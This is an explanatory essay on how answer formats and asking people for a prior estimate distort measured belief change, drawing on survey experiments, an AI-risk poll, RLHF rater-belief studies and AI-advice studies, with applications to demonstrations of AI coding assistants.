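An informal poll shows more clearly how the answer format alone might affect people's answers. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Nathan Young and a colleague describe polling about 570 members of the American public in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They answered by typing a number into a text box, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%.

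Each person then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the risk again.

Before participants read any arguments, their average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates than the others. Young suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable than an empty text box would.

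An older experiment supports his explanation. In 1985, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and 16% chose the last one. Another group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", and 38% chose a higher one. People apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves relative to it.

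People who answered with a slider also changed their answers more often after reading an argument, both upwards and downwards, than people who typed a number. AI Impacts points out that it's hard to hit the same number twice on a slider if you don't remember it. Someone who types 10% can easily type it again. The extra movement among slider users is therefore probably noise, though some people who type may repeat their old number even when their view has shifted slightly.

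The pollsters were surprised that people who used buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed. Most small changes should stay within a range as wide as 5–25%. One possible reason is that 5% is a popular answer and falls on the boundary between two buttons. Someone who believes the risk is exactly 5% could click "1–5%" the first time and "5–25%" the second without changing her mind.

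In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 points, not counting people who saw the control argument. This is weak evidence that the arguments worked. If the roughly 175 people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would have occurred about 7% of the time.

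The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but the poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Only two of the eleven arguments did worse at raising people's estimates of the risk, so it performed roughly as a control should on that measure. However, participants rated only two as more compelling. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case the rating was accurate but irrelevant to whether the argument should affect their estimate of the risk.

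These rankings are also rough. If the pollsters divided 500 people evenly among eleven arguments, about 45 people read each argument, perhaps 15 in each format. A few careless slider movements could easily change an argument's rank.

Most surprisingly, when counterarguments were listed beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, many of whom had called the argument fairly compelling, while 7 raised theirs and 12 didn't change. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the small rise in the main round, even though far fewer people took part. But the pollsters compared different rounds, so something besides the counterarguments could also have differed.

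The people who lowered their estimates may not have been wrong to do so. Someone who finds an argument fairly compelling but the reply to it more compelling should become less worried. People rated only how compelling the argument was, so the poll couldn't show what they thought of the reply.

The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. One reader of the post noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see. The average participant had started at 24%, so a person who trusted the experts should have moved down. The number could also have anchored people who didn't care what experts thought. Either way, it would probably have raised the estimates of people who started at 1%, including those who chose 1% because of the buttons.

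AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The pollsters don't explain how they assigned people to formats, and they found many individual answers hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. The poll is most useful for suggesting what to test properly, especially how the buttons affect first answers.

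### When the distortion cancels

A distorted first answer doesn't always spoil a before-and-after comparison. What matters is whether the second answer has the same distortion:

measured change = real change + (distortion in second answer − distortion in first answer)

Suppose a viewer would expect a coding assistant to succeed 40% of the time before a demonstration and 56% after it. If a badly worded question lowers both answers by 10 points, to 30% and 46%, the change is still 16 points. This is a good reason to use the same wording, order and format both times, even if researchers later think of a better question.

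If the distortion affects only the first answer, she will say 30% and then 56%, and the researcher will measure a change of 26 points. This could happen if a list of AI failures came just before the first question but not the second. It could also happen if the list came before both but had less effect the second time, because the demonstration was fresher in her mind.

If a group that hasn't seen the assistant answers the same two questionnaires, subtracting its change removes the extra 10 points, but only if the distortion is the same in both groups. This group can't reveal whether people rate the assistant highly because it avoided the failures on the list, since its members have no assistant to rate.

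A distortion that shifts both answers equally doesn't change the difference between them, but it can still affect the estimated learning rate. Suppose the assistant succeeded at 80% of the tasks in the demonstration, and both of a viewer's answers are 10 points too low. She appears to have started 50 points from the evidence instead of 40, so her estimated learning rate falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The regression on people's priors handles this better than dividing the averages. If everyone's answers are 10 points too low, the slope is still 0.4, and the error appears as a 4-point drop that is the same for every prior.

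All this assumes that the distortion adds or subtracts the same number of points each time. Some distortions multiply answers instead. If a format halves every estimate, a rise from 20% to 30% becomes a rise from 10% to 15%, so the measured change is half the true one. The researcher can still recover the relative change, since the true and reported estimates both rise by half.

Whether the survey of AI researchers asks about all tasks or all occupations seems to strongly affect how far away they think full automation is, and to have much less effect on the proportion by which their forecasts shrank from one survey to the next. The forecast for all tasks went from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023, a fall of 37%. The forecast for all occupations went from 142 years away to 93, a fall of 35%. The forecast dates themselves moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for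 occupations.

The ends of the scale can prevent a distortion from cancelling. Suppose a flattering question adds 15 points to every answer. Someone who would have gone from 80% to 90% now starts at 95% and can only rise to 100%, so half of her change is lost. In the poll about AI risk, the problem was at the bottom of the scale, where someone who starts at 3% can fall by at most 3 points after reading a counterargument. If buttons led people to start lower, the same counterargument would produce a smaller average fall among them than among people who typed, even if it was equally persuasive to both groups.

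Coarse ranges cause a different problem, because researchers see only the changes that cross a boundary. For example, one button might cover 5–25% and the next 25–45%, with the researcher recording the midpoint, 15% or 35%. The data would then show no change for someone who goes from 6% to 24%, but a 20-point change for someone who goes from 24% to 26%.

These errors can average out in a large group. If people's answers are spread evenly between 5% and 25% and everyone rises by 8 points, 40% of them will cross the boundary. Each of those people will appear to have moved 20 points, so the average measured change will be 8 points, which is correct. But many people choose round numbers, so their answers aren't spread evenly. If everyone starts at 20% and rises by 8 points, they all cross the boundary and the measured change is 20 points. If the question's wording lowers both answers by 10 points,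 everyone goes from 10% to 18%, nobody crosses the boundary and the measured change is zero.

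## Does answering first change how much people learn?

Even a perfectly worded first question might change how much people learn afterward. Someone who has just told a researcher that a coding assistant will succeed 40% of the time may learn less from a demonstration than she would have if nobody had asked. Or the question might make her watch more carefully and learn more.

An ordinary before-and-after study can't detect either effect. Everyone in it answers the first question, including the people who never see the demonstration, so nobody knows how they would have responded if they hadn't been asked that question.

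### Four groups instead of two

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed randomising the first question as well as the exposure, which produces four groups. Half of the participants answer a question beforehand and half don't. Half of each group then see the demonstration, and everyone answers at the end. These invented final answers continue the coding example:

| | Saw the demonstration | Saw nothing | Difference |
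|---|---|---|---|
| Answered beforehand | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| Didn't answer beforehand | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The effect of asking first is the difference between the two differences:

(60 − 44) − (60 − 40) = −4 points

The demonstration raised expectations by 20 points among people who had not answered a question beforehand, but by only 16 among people who had. Answering first reduced the effect by a fifth. If the assistant succeeded at 80% of the tasks in the demonstration, the learning rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

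The first question had two effects that cancelled out. It raised people's final answers by 4 points even if they saw no demonstration, perhaps because they thought about the matter twice, and it reduced their response to the demonstration by 4 points. Both groups that saw the demonstration therefore ended at 60%, so a researcher who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that the first question did no harm.

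The −4 could come from consistency pressure or from people reconsidering their views as they answered the first question. If that question led them to conclusions that the demonstration would have prompted anyway, they learned the same amount but did some of the learning before the demonstration.

Few researchers use all four groups, partly because the design needs so many people. If final answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 50 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the demonstration's 20-point effect, but the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference takes about 4,900. The difference is a fifth as large as the effect, which multiplies the required sample by 25. Estimating it also combines the random errors of four smaller groups, which multiplies the sample by another 4. About 3,000 people are enough if adjusting for the first answers halves the standard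 error in the groups that gave them.

With a smaller sample, it can be a mistake to ignore the difference just because a test finds that it isn't statistically significant. Liu and Zhang show this using an experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which 453 participants each answered two versions of a question in random order, rating their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". On a three-point scale, support was 0.28 points lower for "welfare".

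Liu and Zhang then altered the data to imitate an after-effect of the first question, subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This would shrink the combined estimate from 0.28 to about 0.18, a loss of more than a third. But the usual test, which checks whether the effect is the same in people's first and second answers, still showed no significant difference. Liu and Zhang advise researchers not to let this test decide how they analyse their data.

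### A guess about peas

Laboratory evidence suggests that answering first can greatly reduce how much people learn. In an experiment from their 2011 working paper, Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 University of Bonn students to estimate how many peas were in a bowl that held 3,000. Students who came within 5% earned €10, and larger errors reduced the payment by 50 cents for every 5 percentage points.

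Twenty-eight of the students wrote down an estimate after looking at the bowl, and the experimenter came over and recorded it. He then told everyone in writing that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average, that such averages are often close to the truth, and that students could revise their estimates. The other 26 students looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing down until they had read the same information. Neither group knew beforehand that they would get help.

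The information was useful, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer than 2,615 to the true count of 3,000. Yet many students kept their first estimate or stayed close to it. Only 28% of the students who had written down a first estimate finished within 300 peas of 2,615, compared with 54% of those who hadn't. The first group's final estimates were also 512 peas further from the truth on average, which is about 17% of the bowl, or roughly €1.70 in lost earnings.

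The size of this effect is very uncertain. The p-value was just under 0.01 in one of the two tests, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 900 peas. The students sat around the bowl in four group sessions, and everyone in a session seems to have followed the same procedure. If so, anything unusual about one session would have affected about a quarter of the sample. The 26 students also never gave a first estimate, so we can't rule out that they were already better at judging the number of peas.

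Falk and Zimmermann think the students wanted to look consistent. They tested that motive directly in a separate experiment on counting letters, by varying whether someone else would judge the gap between people's answers. In the pea experiment, they argue for it by ruling out other explanations. They reason that students in both groups must have formed a belief about the peas, so a private dislike of contradicting oneself, or a reluctance to think again, should have affected both groups equally. A wish to look consistent would affect only the students who had stated a number, because only they could be seen to change it.

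They also consider whether writing down an estimate made students try harder and so trust their own judgement more. If so, the students' final estimates should have been better, but they were worse.

Both arguments are incomplete. Someone who looks at a bowl without having to answer may think only "a few thousand", and then 2,615 doesn't contradict anything she believes. A student who has written 1,800 has a definite number to anchor on, even if she doesn't care about seeming consistent. Writing it down might also have made her more confident without making her more accurate.

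In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) again found that writing down an initial estimate made people's final beliefs substantially less accurate. This time they attributed the effect to "an internal desire to act consistently", whereas the working paper had put more weight on reputation. If the later explanation is right, making a survey anonymous won't solve the problem, because people will still want to be consistent with their first answers.

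A first answer can affect what people do as well as what they believe. In another experiment in the 2011 paper, 64 students filled in a questionnaire. For half of them, it included a hypothetical question about how much of €15 they would give to charity. Later, everyone received a real €15 and could donate some of it.

Students who answered the hypothetical question named €4.27 on average and later gave €5.38, while the other students gave €7.63. Falk and Zimmermann describe donations as 42% lower after the hypothetical question, but €5.38 is 29% less than €7.63; the gap is 42% of the smaller amount. About two-thirds of the students who named a figure gave exactly that amount.

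Falk and Zimmermann had expected people to exaggerate their generosity when answering the hypothetical question. They suspect that the answers were low because only the real request listed specific charities. If so, a poorly designed question drew misleadingly low answers and also reduced what people later gave. Researchers who only compared the hypothetical answers with the later donations would have concluded that the real request raised donations by €1.11, from €4.27 to €5.38. Judging by the students who skipped the question, the increase would have been about €3.36 if the question hadn't been asked first.

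### Smaller losses in surveys

Clifford and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in average effects between repeated-measures designs, which ask people twice, and post-only designs, which ask only afterwards. They compared the designs in six experiments, two with students and four with people recruited online, and recommended asking twice whenever possible.

One argument is that people can't stick to an answer they've forgotten. In one study, 965 students gave their views on genetically modified food before and after reading a message about it. Although 40.5% gave a different answer the second time, many of them said their views hadn't changed.

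But the six experiments had only about 8,000 participants in total, or roughly 1,300 each. That is too few for any one experiment to reliably detect an effect shrinking by a fifth.

Jordan and colleagues therefore ran a much larger test in the summer of 2024. They gave six political science experiments, including four of Clifford and colleagues' own, to 13,163 American adults. For each person, they randomly chose two experiments to run with a single question and four to run with an earlier question as well. The participants came from AmeriSpeak, which recruits its panel by random sampling, and from Prolific and Lucid, where people sign themselves up.

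Three of the experiments effectively used four-group designs. In one, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget, and everyone then rated their support for aid. Learning this fact raised support by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 among AmeriSpeak members who hadn't answered beforehand, and by 0.065, or 26% less, among those who had.

The other three experiments tested wording, and the earlier question was the alternative version of the later one. For example, someone might rate support for "welfare" and, later in the survey, for "assistance to the poor". The table shows how much larger or smaller the effect was when people answered twice:

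| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about foreign aid | −26% | −39% | −12% |
| Party positions on importing drugs | −56% | −25% | −30% |
| Messages for or against modified food | −20% | −10% | −14% |
| "Welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action for women or minorities | −17% | −43% | −15% |
| Addiction clinic nearby or further away | −11% | +77% | +8% |

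Sixteen of the 18 effects were smaller when people answered twice, though only five of those reductions were statistically significant on their own. Jordan and colleagues combined all 18 and estimated an average reduction of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 28.5%. The simple average of the effects was also 20% lower when people answered twice (0.094) than when they answered once (0.118).

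The reduction was much the same in all three samples, even though the typical Prolific member took at least 30 surveys a month and the typical AmeriSpeak member took two. Within each sample, people who took many surveys also responded much like people who took few, so practice at taking surveys doesn't seem to matter.

The first three experiments are the most relevant to before-and-after studies of AI because everyone in them who answered beforehand answered the same question. Liu and Zhang suggest that a shared first question is less worrying, since its average effect may well be the same in every group and cancel out. That's reasonable if the question simply makes everyone a little more positive. It's less convincing if people feel pressure to stay consistent with their first answer, because someone who sees nothing new has no reason to change her answer, so the pressure doesn't affect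 her. In these three experiments, the combined reduction was 21% and statistically significant.

McDonald and Hanmer (2025) found the opposite in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. They tested whether asking people repeatedly would anchor them to their first opinion or give them a chance to revise it. In two survey experiments, the evidence favoured revision, and asking repeatedly made the effects larger. A 20% loss is still a sensible guess for a new study, but it isn't a constant.

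In an earlier version of their paper, Jordan and colleagues still recommended repeated measures for most survey experiments because the gain in precision was so large. The revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends them for "many" applications.

### Do people need to remember their first answer?

If people change their answers less because they remember what they first said, putting more questions between the two answers should reduce the effect. Jordan and colleagues tested this by randomly varying how much of the survey came in between, from nothing to about 20 short items.

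The extra distance didn't help, since each additional item was associated with an effect smaller by 1.2% to 1.4% of the average. Jordan and colleagues call this negligible, although over ten items it would add up to 12% to 14%. They also note that people with a long gap had usually taken part in other repeated-measures experiments in between, which may have changed how they answered. Most people finished the survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so the results don't show what happens after a gap of days.

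Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their views had changed since the earlier question. They collected 26,333 responses across the three experiments where the same question appeared twice. In about 70% of these, people had given the same answer both times. When the answer had changed, only 39% of people reported the change correctly. Half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction.

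Answering beforehand reduced the effect by 54% among people who described their own answers accurately, and by a statistically insignificant 2% among everyone else. A natural explanation is that people who remember their first answer feel pressure to repeat it.

Jordan and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. People didn't report whether their views had changed until after the treatment, and the treatment affected who reported accurately. Among people who received the treatment, 34% were inaccurate, compared with 29% of the others. People whose views changed have to notice the change to report it accurately, whereas people whose views stayed the same can be accurate just by answering "about the same".

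An invented example shows how that could create the pattern. Suppose 100 people watch a demonstration and feel no pressure to be consistent. Fifty raise their estimates by 20 points and 50 don't change theirs, so the average rise is 10 points. If 80% of those who didn't change correctly report whether they changed, but only 40% of those who did change report it correctly, the accurate group contains 40 people who didn't change and 20 who did. Their average rise is 6.7 points, a third less than the true average. The inaccurate group contains 10 who didn't change and 30 who did, with an average rise of 15 points.

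The 80% and 40% are close to the real rates, so sorting alone could explain much of the gap between 54% and 2%. Memory may still matter, but this comparison can't show how much.

### When the biased estimate is closer to the truth

Despite the 20% loss, asking first had a large benefit. In samples of the same size, it cut the standard error of the estimated effect by a median of 49%. A study that asks twice will tend to underestimate the effect, but its estimates will vary much less.

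Jordan and colleagues simulated this trade-off 100,000 times, with a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. They assumed that a repeated-measures design shrinks the measured effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 respondents, post-only estimates were off by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.052 for repeated-measures estimates. The repeated-measures study detected an effect 89% of the time, and the post-only study 52% of the time. With about 1,600 respondents, the average errors were almost identical, at 0.040 for post-only and 0.041 for repeated measures.

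The break-even point is easy to calculate from the same figures. (The calculation is arithmetic, not a result that Jordan and colleagues report.) Suppose the true effect is k times the standard error of a post-only study. If we count that standard error as 1, the repeated-measures study has a bias of 0.2k and a standard error of 0.5. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is:

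√((0.2k)² + 0.5²)

This equals 1 when k is about 4.3. Below that, asking first gives the more accurate estimate of the average effect, and above it the post-only design does. Here are the typical errors for a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations:

| Respondents | Post-only | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 0.042 |

The post-only design is better for very large studies because recruiting more people reduces random error but not bias. With enough respondents, the post-only estimate approaches 0.20, while the other estimate settles at 0.16. The break-even point in this example is about 1,900 respondents. It comes slightly earlier in the simulation, at just under 4 standard errors, because squaring gives large errors more weight and post-only studies produce more of them.

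The break-even point of 4.3 standard errors is uncertain. If the true loss is within the confidence interval, from 11.5% to 28.5%, the break-even point is between 3.0 and 7.5 standard errors. For an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, that corresponds to between about 900 and 5,700 respondents.

The break-even point is also probably too high for a typical study of an AI demonstration. The halved standard error is a median across all 18 results, including the wording experiments, in which each person sees both versions. In the other experiments, where some people get the treatment and others don't, the median loss was 25% and the median cut in the standard error was 41%. With those figures, the break-even point falls to 3.2 standard errors.

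Demonstrations can also have much larger effects than political messages. In the coding example, the true effect was 20 points and the standard deviation was 25. In a post-only study, that effect would be 4.3 standard errors with about 120 people and 3.2 with about 65. If asking first removes the same share of a large effect as of a small one, even a modest study could measure the average effect more accurately by asking only afterward. Nobody knows whether the share would stay the same, since the messages in Jordan and colleagues' experiments were short and their effects much smaller.

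Even when asking first gives the better estimate, its 95% confidence interval contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the 400-person example, the interval would contain the true effect about 87% of the time, and at the break-even point, only about 59% of the time.

Researchers can't be sure how much to correct for asking first on a new topic, because the 18 results ranged from a 56% loss to a 77% gain in the effect, though much of that spread is noise. If asking first always removed exactly 20% of an effect, researchers could remove the bias by dividing their estimates by 0.8, and the standard error would still be only about 63% as large as in a post-only study.

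None of this matters much to a researcher who only wants to know whether a demonstration raises or lowers expectations. Asking first shrinks the effect by a fifth but halves the standard error, so the ratio of effect to standard error rises by 60%, which makes an effect easier to detect in a study of any size.

### Peas, politics and AI demonstrations

A written guess would naturally matter more in the pea experiment than in a survey. The experimenter recorded each student's estimate in person, and the students revised it on the same answer sheet, so they didn't have to remember it. A survey respondent clicks an answer that nobody appears to read, and a few minutes later may not notice that she has given a different one.

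People also have more settled views about politics than about the number of peas in a bowl. Someone who has opposed foreign aid for 20 years is already committed to that position, so stating it in a survey adds little. But people come to a laboratory with no opinion about the peas, so writing down 1,800 may create a new belief.

But Falk and Zimmermann also found an effect with written questions, so the difference isn't simply between laboratories and surveys. They asked 95 students whether a murderer should stay in prison for life. When students answered only this question, 92% agreed. When they had first answered a question about whether everyone deserves a second chance, 68% agreed. Agreeing that everyone deserves a second chance is a reason to oppose life in prison, and this conflict between the questions may matter more than where people answered them. The first question could also have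 lowered agreement by making students think about mercy, without any pressure to be consistent.

The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Falk and Zimmermann measured how far each person's final answer was from the truth, while the survey researchers measured average effects. If the evidence would move some people up and others down, asking first can make everyone learn less without changing the average.

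Suppose an assistant succeeds at 60% of its tasks in a demonstration, and half the viewers expected 40% and half expected 80%. With a learning rate of 0.5, their final estimates are 50% and 70%. If answering beforehand lowers the rate to 0.3, their final estimates are 46% and 74%. The average is 60% either way, so a four-group comparison of averages would miss the effect, but the standard deviation of the final answers would be 14 points instead of 10. The surveys mostly avoided this problem because their treatments should have pushed people in a known direction, but people's expectations of an AI system are likely to fall on both sides of the evidence.

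None of these experiments involved an AI system, so applying them to AI demonstrations takes some guesswork. A forecast of an assistant's success rate is much like an estimate of the number of peas. It's a single, easily remembered number that many people have never thought about before, and the evidence arrives soon afterwards. If the viewer also gives her forecast to an interviewer, the laboratory results are probably the better guide. A question about whether AI is good for society is closer to the one about foreign aid.

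Demonstrations might also put less pressure on people to stay consistent than the pea experiment did. The students had to take the researchers' word for what some strangers had guessed, while a viewer who watches an assistant complete eight tasks out of ten sees the evidence herself. Falk and Zimmermann point out that sticking to an earlier position isn't a sign of strength when circumstances have clearly changed. The assistant hasn't changed, but having now seen it work is a respectable reason for the viewer to give a new answer.

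A four-group study of an AI demonstration could settle much of this. In the coding example, the study would need about 500 people to detect whether asking first cuts the effect in half, and about 3,000 to detect whether it cuts the effect by a fifth.

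## Does answering first bias the feedback people give on an AI system?

Answering a question before a demonstration can reduce how much people learn from it, and might also affect the feedback they give afterwards. If answering a survey first makes people rate an assistant's answers more generously, the survey also influences what an assistant trained on those ratings learns.

The effect of holding an expectation is easy to confuse with the effect of stating it. Someone who expects an assistant to be excellent may rate its answers higher than a sceptic would, even if nobody asks what she expects. If stating her expectation makes her rate them higher still, the survey has added to her bias; otherwise, it has only recorded a bias she already had.

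Researchers can study the effect of having a prior belief by giving people different beliefs about the same system and comparing their feedback. To study the effect of stating a prior belief, they have to choose at random whom to ask, without trying to change anyone's beliefs.

### How beliefs about an AI affect feedback

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge an AI's behaviour partly by what they think it can do. Suppose one video shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. But a rater who thinks the car is clumsy should choose the inland road, because otherwise the car may learn to take the cliff road and then drive off it.

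In their simplest example, the safe choice is worth 0. The risky choice leads to a further decision, which is worth 10 if the car gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If p is the chance that the car gets it right, the risky choice is worth:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A rater who puts p at 0.8 values the risky choice at 6 points and prefers it, while a rater who puts p at 0.3 values it at −4 and prefers the safe choice. They want the same things from the car and have watched the same videos, but they give opposite feedback. Which of them is right depends on how well the car will drive after training, which they can only guess.

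Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater's wrong belief can harm the trained system. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ points, the system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point lowers the total by at most 10 points. The proof covers only simple systems that learn a separate action for every situation, and it assumes the rater's choices contain no random noise.

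To find out whether real people's beliefs affect their feedback, the researchers recruited 259 people online to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. The car drove legally in every video, but in each pair it drove faster and more riskily in one video than in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched nothing.

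People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for safer driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we ignore ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further towards safety than one from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

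This result depends on some debatable choices. The researchers dropped 113 of the 259 participants for failing quality checks and analysed only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The videos could have influenced which answers people felt that confident about, so the difference between the groups may come partly from which answers were included.

The study also doesn't fully separate the effect of holding a belief from the effect of stating it. Both groups that watched a video then wrote about which skills the car still needed to learn, while the third group didn't. Someone who has just written "it needs to stay in its lane" might choose safer driving partly to be consistent. Since both video groups wrote comments, the difference between them shows that the content of the video affected their choices, but the effect might have been smaller if they hadn't written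 anything.

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to study what wrong beliefs do to the trained system. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and it made some of its moves at random. A simulated rater compared the agent's paths while assuming that it made a certain share of random moves, and the researchers then trained the agent on these preferences. The table shows the agent's average score, where higher is better:

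| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent made none | Agent made 10% | Agent made 30% | Agent made 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

In three of the four columns, the rater with the correct belief trained the best agent. But when the agent made 10% of its moves at random, a rater who thought it made none trained a better agent than one who knew the truth. Wrong beliefs did the most harm when the agent was flawless. A rater who assumed that 30% of its moves were random cut its score from 7.9 to 1.7. These results show that false beliefs about an AI's abilities can harm training, but not how much harm real raters' beliefs do.

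Beliefs about an AI's motives can matter too. *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an MIT News article by Zewe, describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers randomly split them into thirds and told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and the last that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

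Afterwards, 88% of the people who had heard that the chatbot was caring believed what they had heard, compared with 79% of those who had heard it was neutral and 44% of those who had heard it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot's advice more highly. The effects were larger for the GPT-3 chatbot than for ELIZA.

Some of those higher ratings may have been fair. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, so it replied more positively, and this difference grew as the conversation went on. By the end, the groups were rating different output. The driving study avoided this problem because raters couldn't affect what happened in the videos.

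People's general attitudes to AI can predict their feedback even when there's a correct answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, including the errors. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

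People with more negative attitudes corrected the AI more often. They changed more figures that were already right, but they also missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers did not randomly assign these attitudes, so sceptics may just be people who check things carefully.

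### Judging before seeing someone else's answer

Experiments on taking advice come closer to isolating the effect of stating an answer. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) paid students to estimate the calories in 20 foods using other people's estimates.

In their first experiment, 34 students gave their own estimate for each food, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. Another 33 students were never told what the food was and had to estimate the calories in "food K", for example, using only six other people's estimates. Their average error was 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for the students who knew the food.

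Students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Their first estimates were off by 91.2 calories on average. The advice improved their final answers, but only to about the accuracy of the average of two random people's estimates (an error of 74.1 calories). If they had averaged their own estimate with the five others, their error would have been 55.2 calories.

This looks like consistency pressure, but a second experiment suggests otherwise. It had 89 students, and none of them gave a first estimate. The errors were almost the same as before:

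| | Knew the food | Didn't know the food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who knew the food gave a first estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 | 10.2 |
| Nobody gave a first estimate | 76.0 | 66.1 | 9.9 |

Having an opinion seems to have made students worse at using advice, even if they never stated it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think this is because people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. They doubt that anchoring or commitment explains the result, because the students in the second experiment hadn't stated a number to anchor on. The students also worked alone, on questions that weren't personal, and earned more for accurate answers. In a paper on taking another person's perspective, published the same year, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) also found that the pattern held when people gave no first estimate.

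However, the comparison between the two experiments is imprecise. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to 12 calories for the difference between 10.2 and 9.9. Stating an estimate could therefore have had no effect, or one as large as the disadvantage of knowing the food. In Falk and Zimmermann's pea experiment, writing down a guess did make students less accurate.

A third experiment tested whether people could use their own knowledge without giving it too much weight. Students first estimated the calories in an unnamed food from five other people's estimates, with an average error of 63.9. When they then learned what the food was, they changed their estimate about 80% of the time, but their average error hardly changed (66.2). Students who knew the food from the start had an average error of 78.2.

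This suggests that people might make better use of an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own opinion. But these students had five or six independent estimates to compare, so one bad estimate did limited harm. Someone who sees a single answer from an AI has nothing to compare it with, so she may anchor on it even if it's wrong.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional decision first. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

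Participants who answered first also rated the AI's advice as less useful, which is closer to direct evidence that answering first changes feedback. They may have become attached to their own decisions. But the advice may really have been less useful to them, since a radiologist who has already found a fracture gains little when the AI points it out. With only 19 participants, a few habitual sceptics could also have made a large difference to the ratings.

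A survey about what a radiologist expects from an AI should also affect her later feedback less than recording a provisional diagnosis does. If she has written "no fracture", she has to contradict herself to accept the AI's claim that there is one. If she has only written that the AI will be right 80% of the time, she can accept or reject any particular answer without contradicting herself.

### When it's reasonable to follow the AI

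In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to treating people's reliance on an AI as a bias. His main example is a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, and they chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. In the real test of the first experiment, they reversed some of its predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%.

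Participants often followed the reversed predictions, and the researchers called this anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who have good reason to believe an AI is 85% accurate should usually follow it. In a second experiment, people with AI help did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

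Collins thinks people rely on AI too little more often than too much. He cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, which found that people and AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

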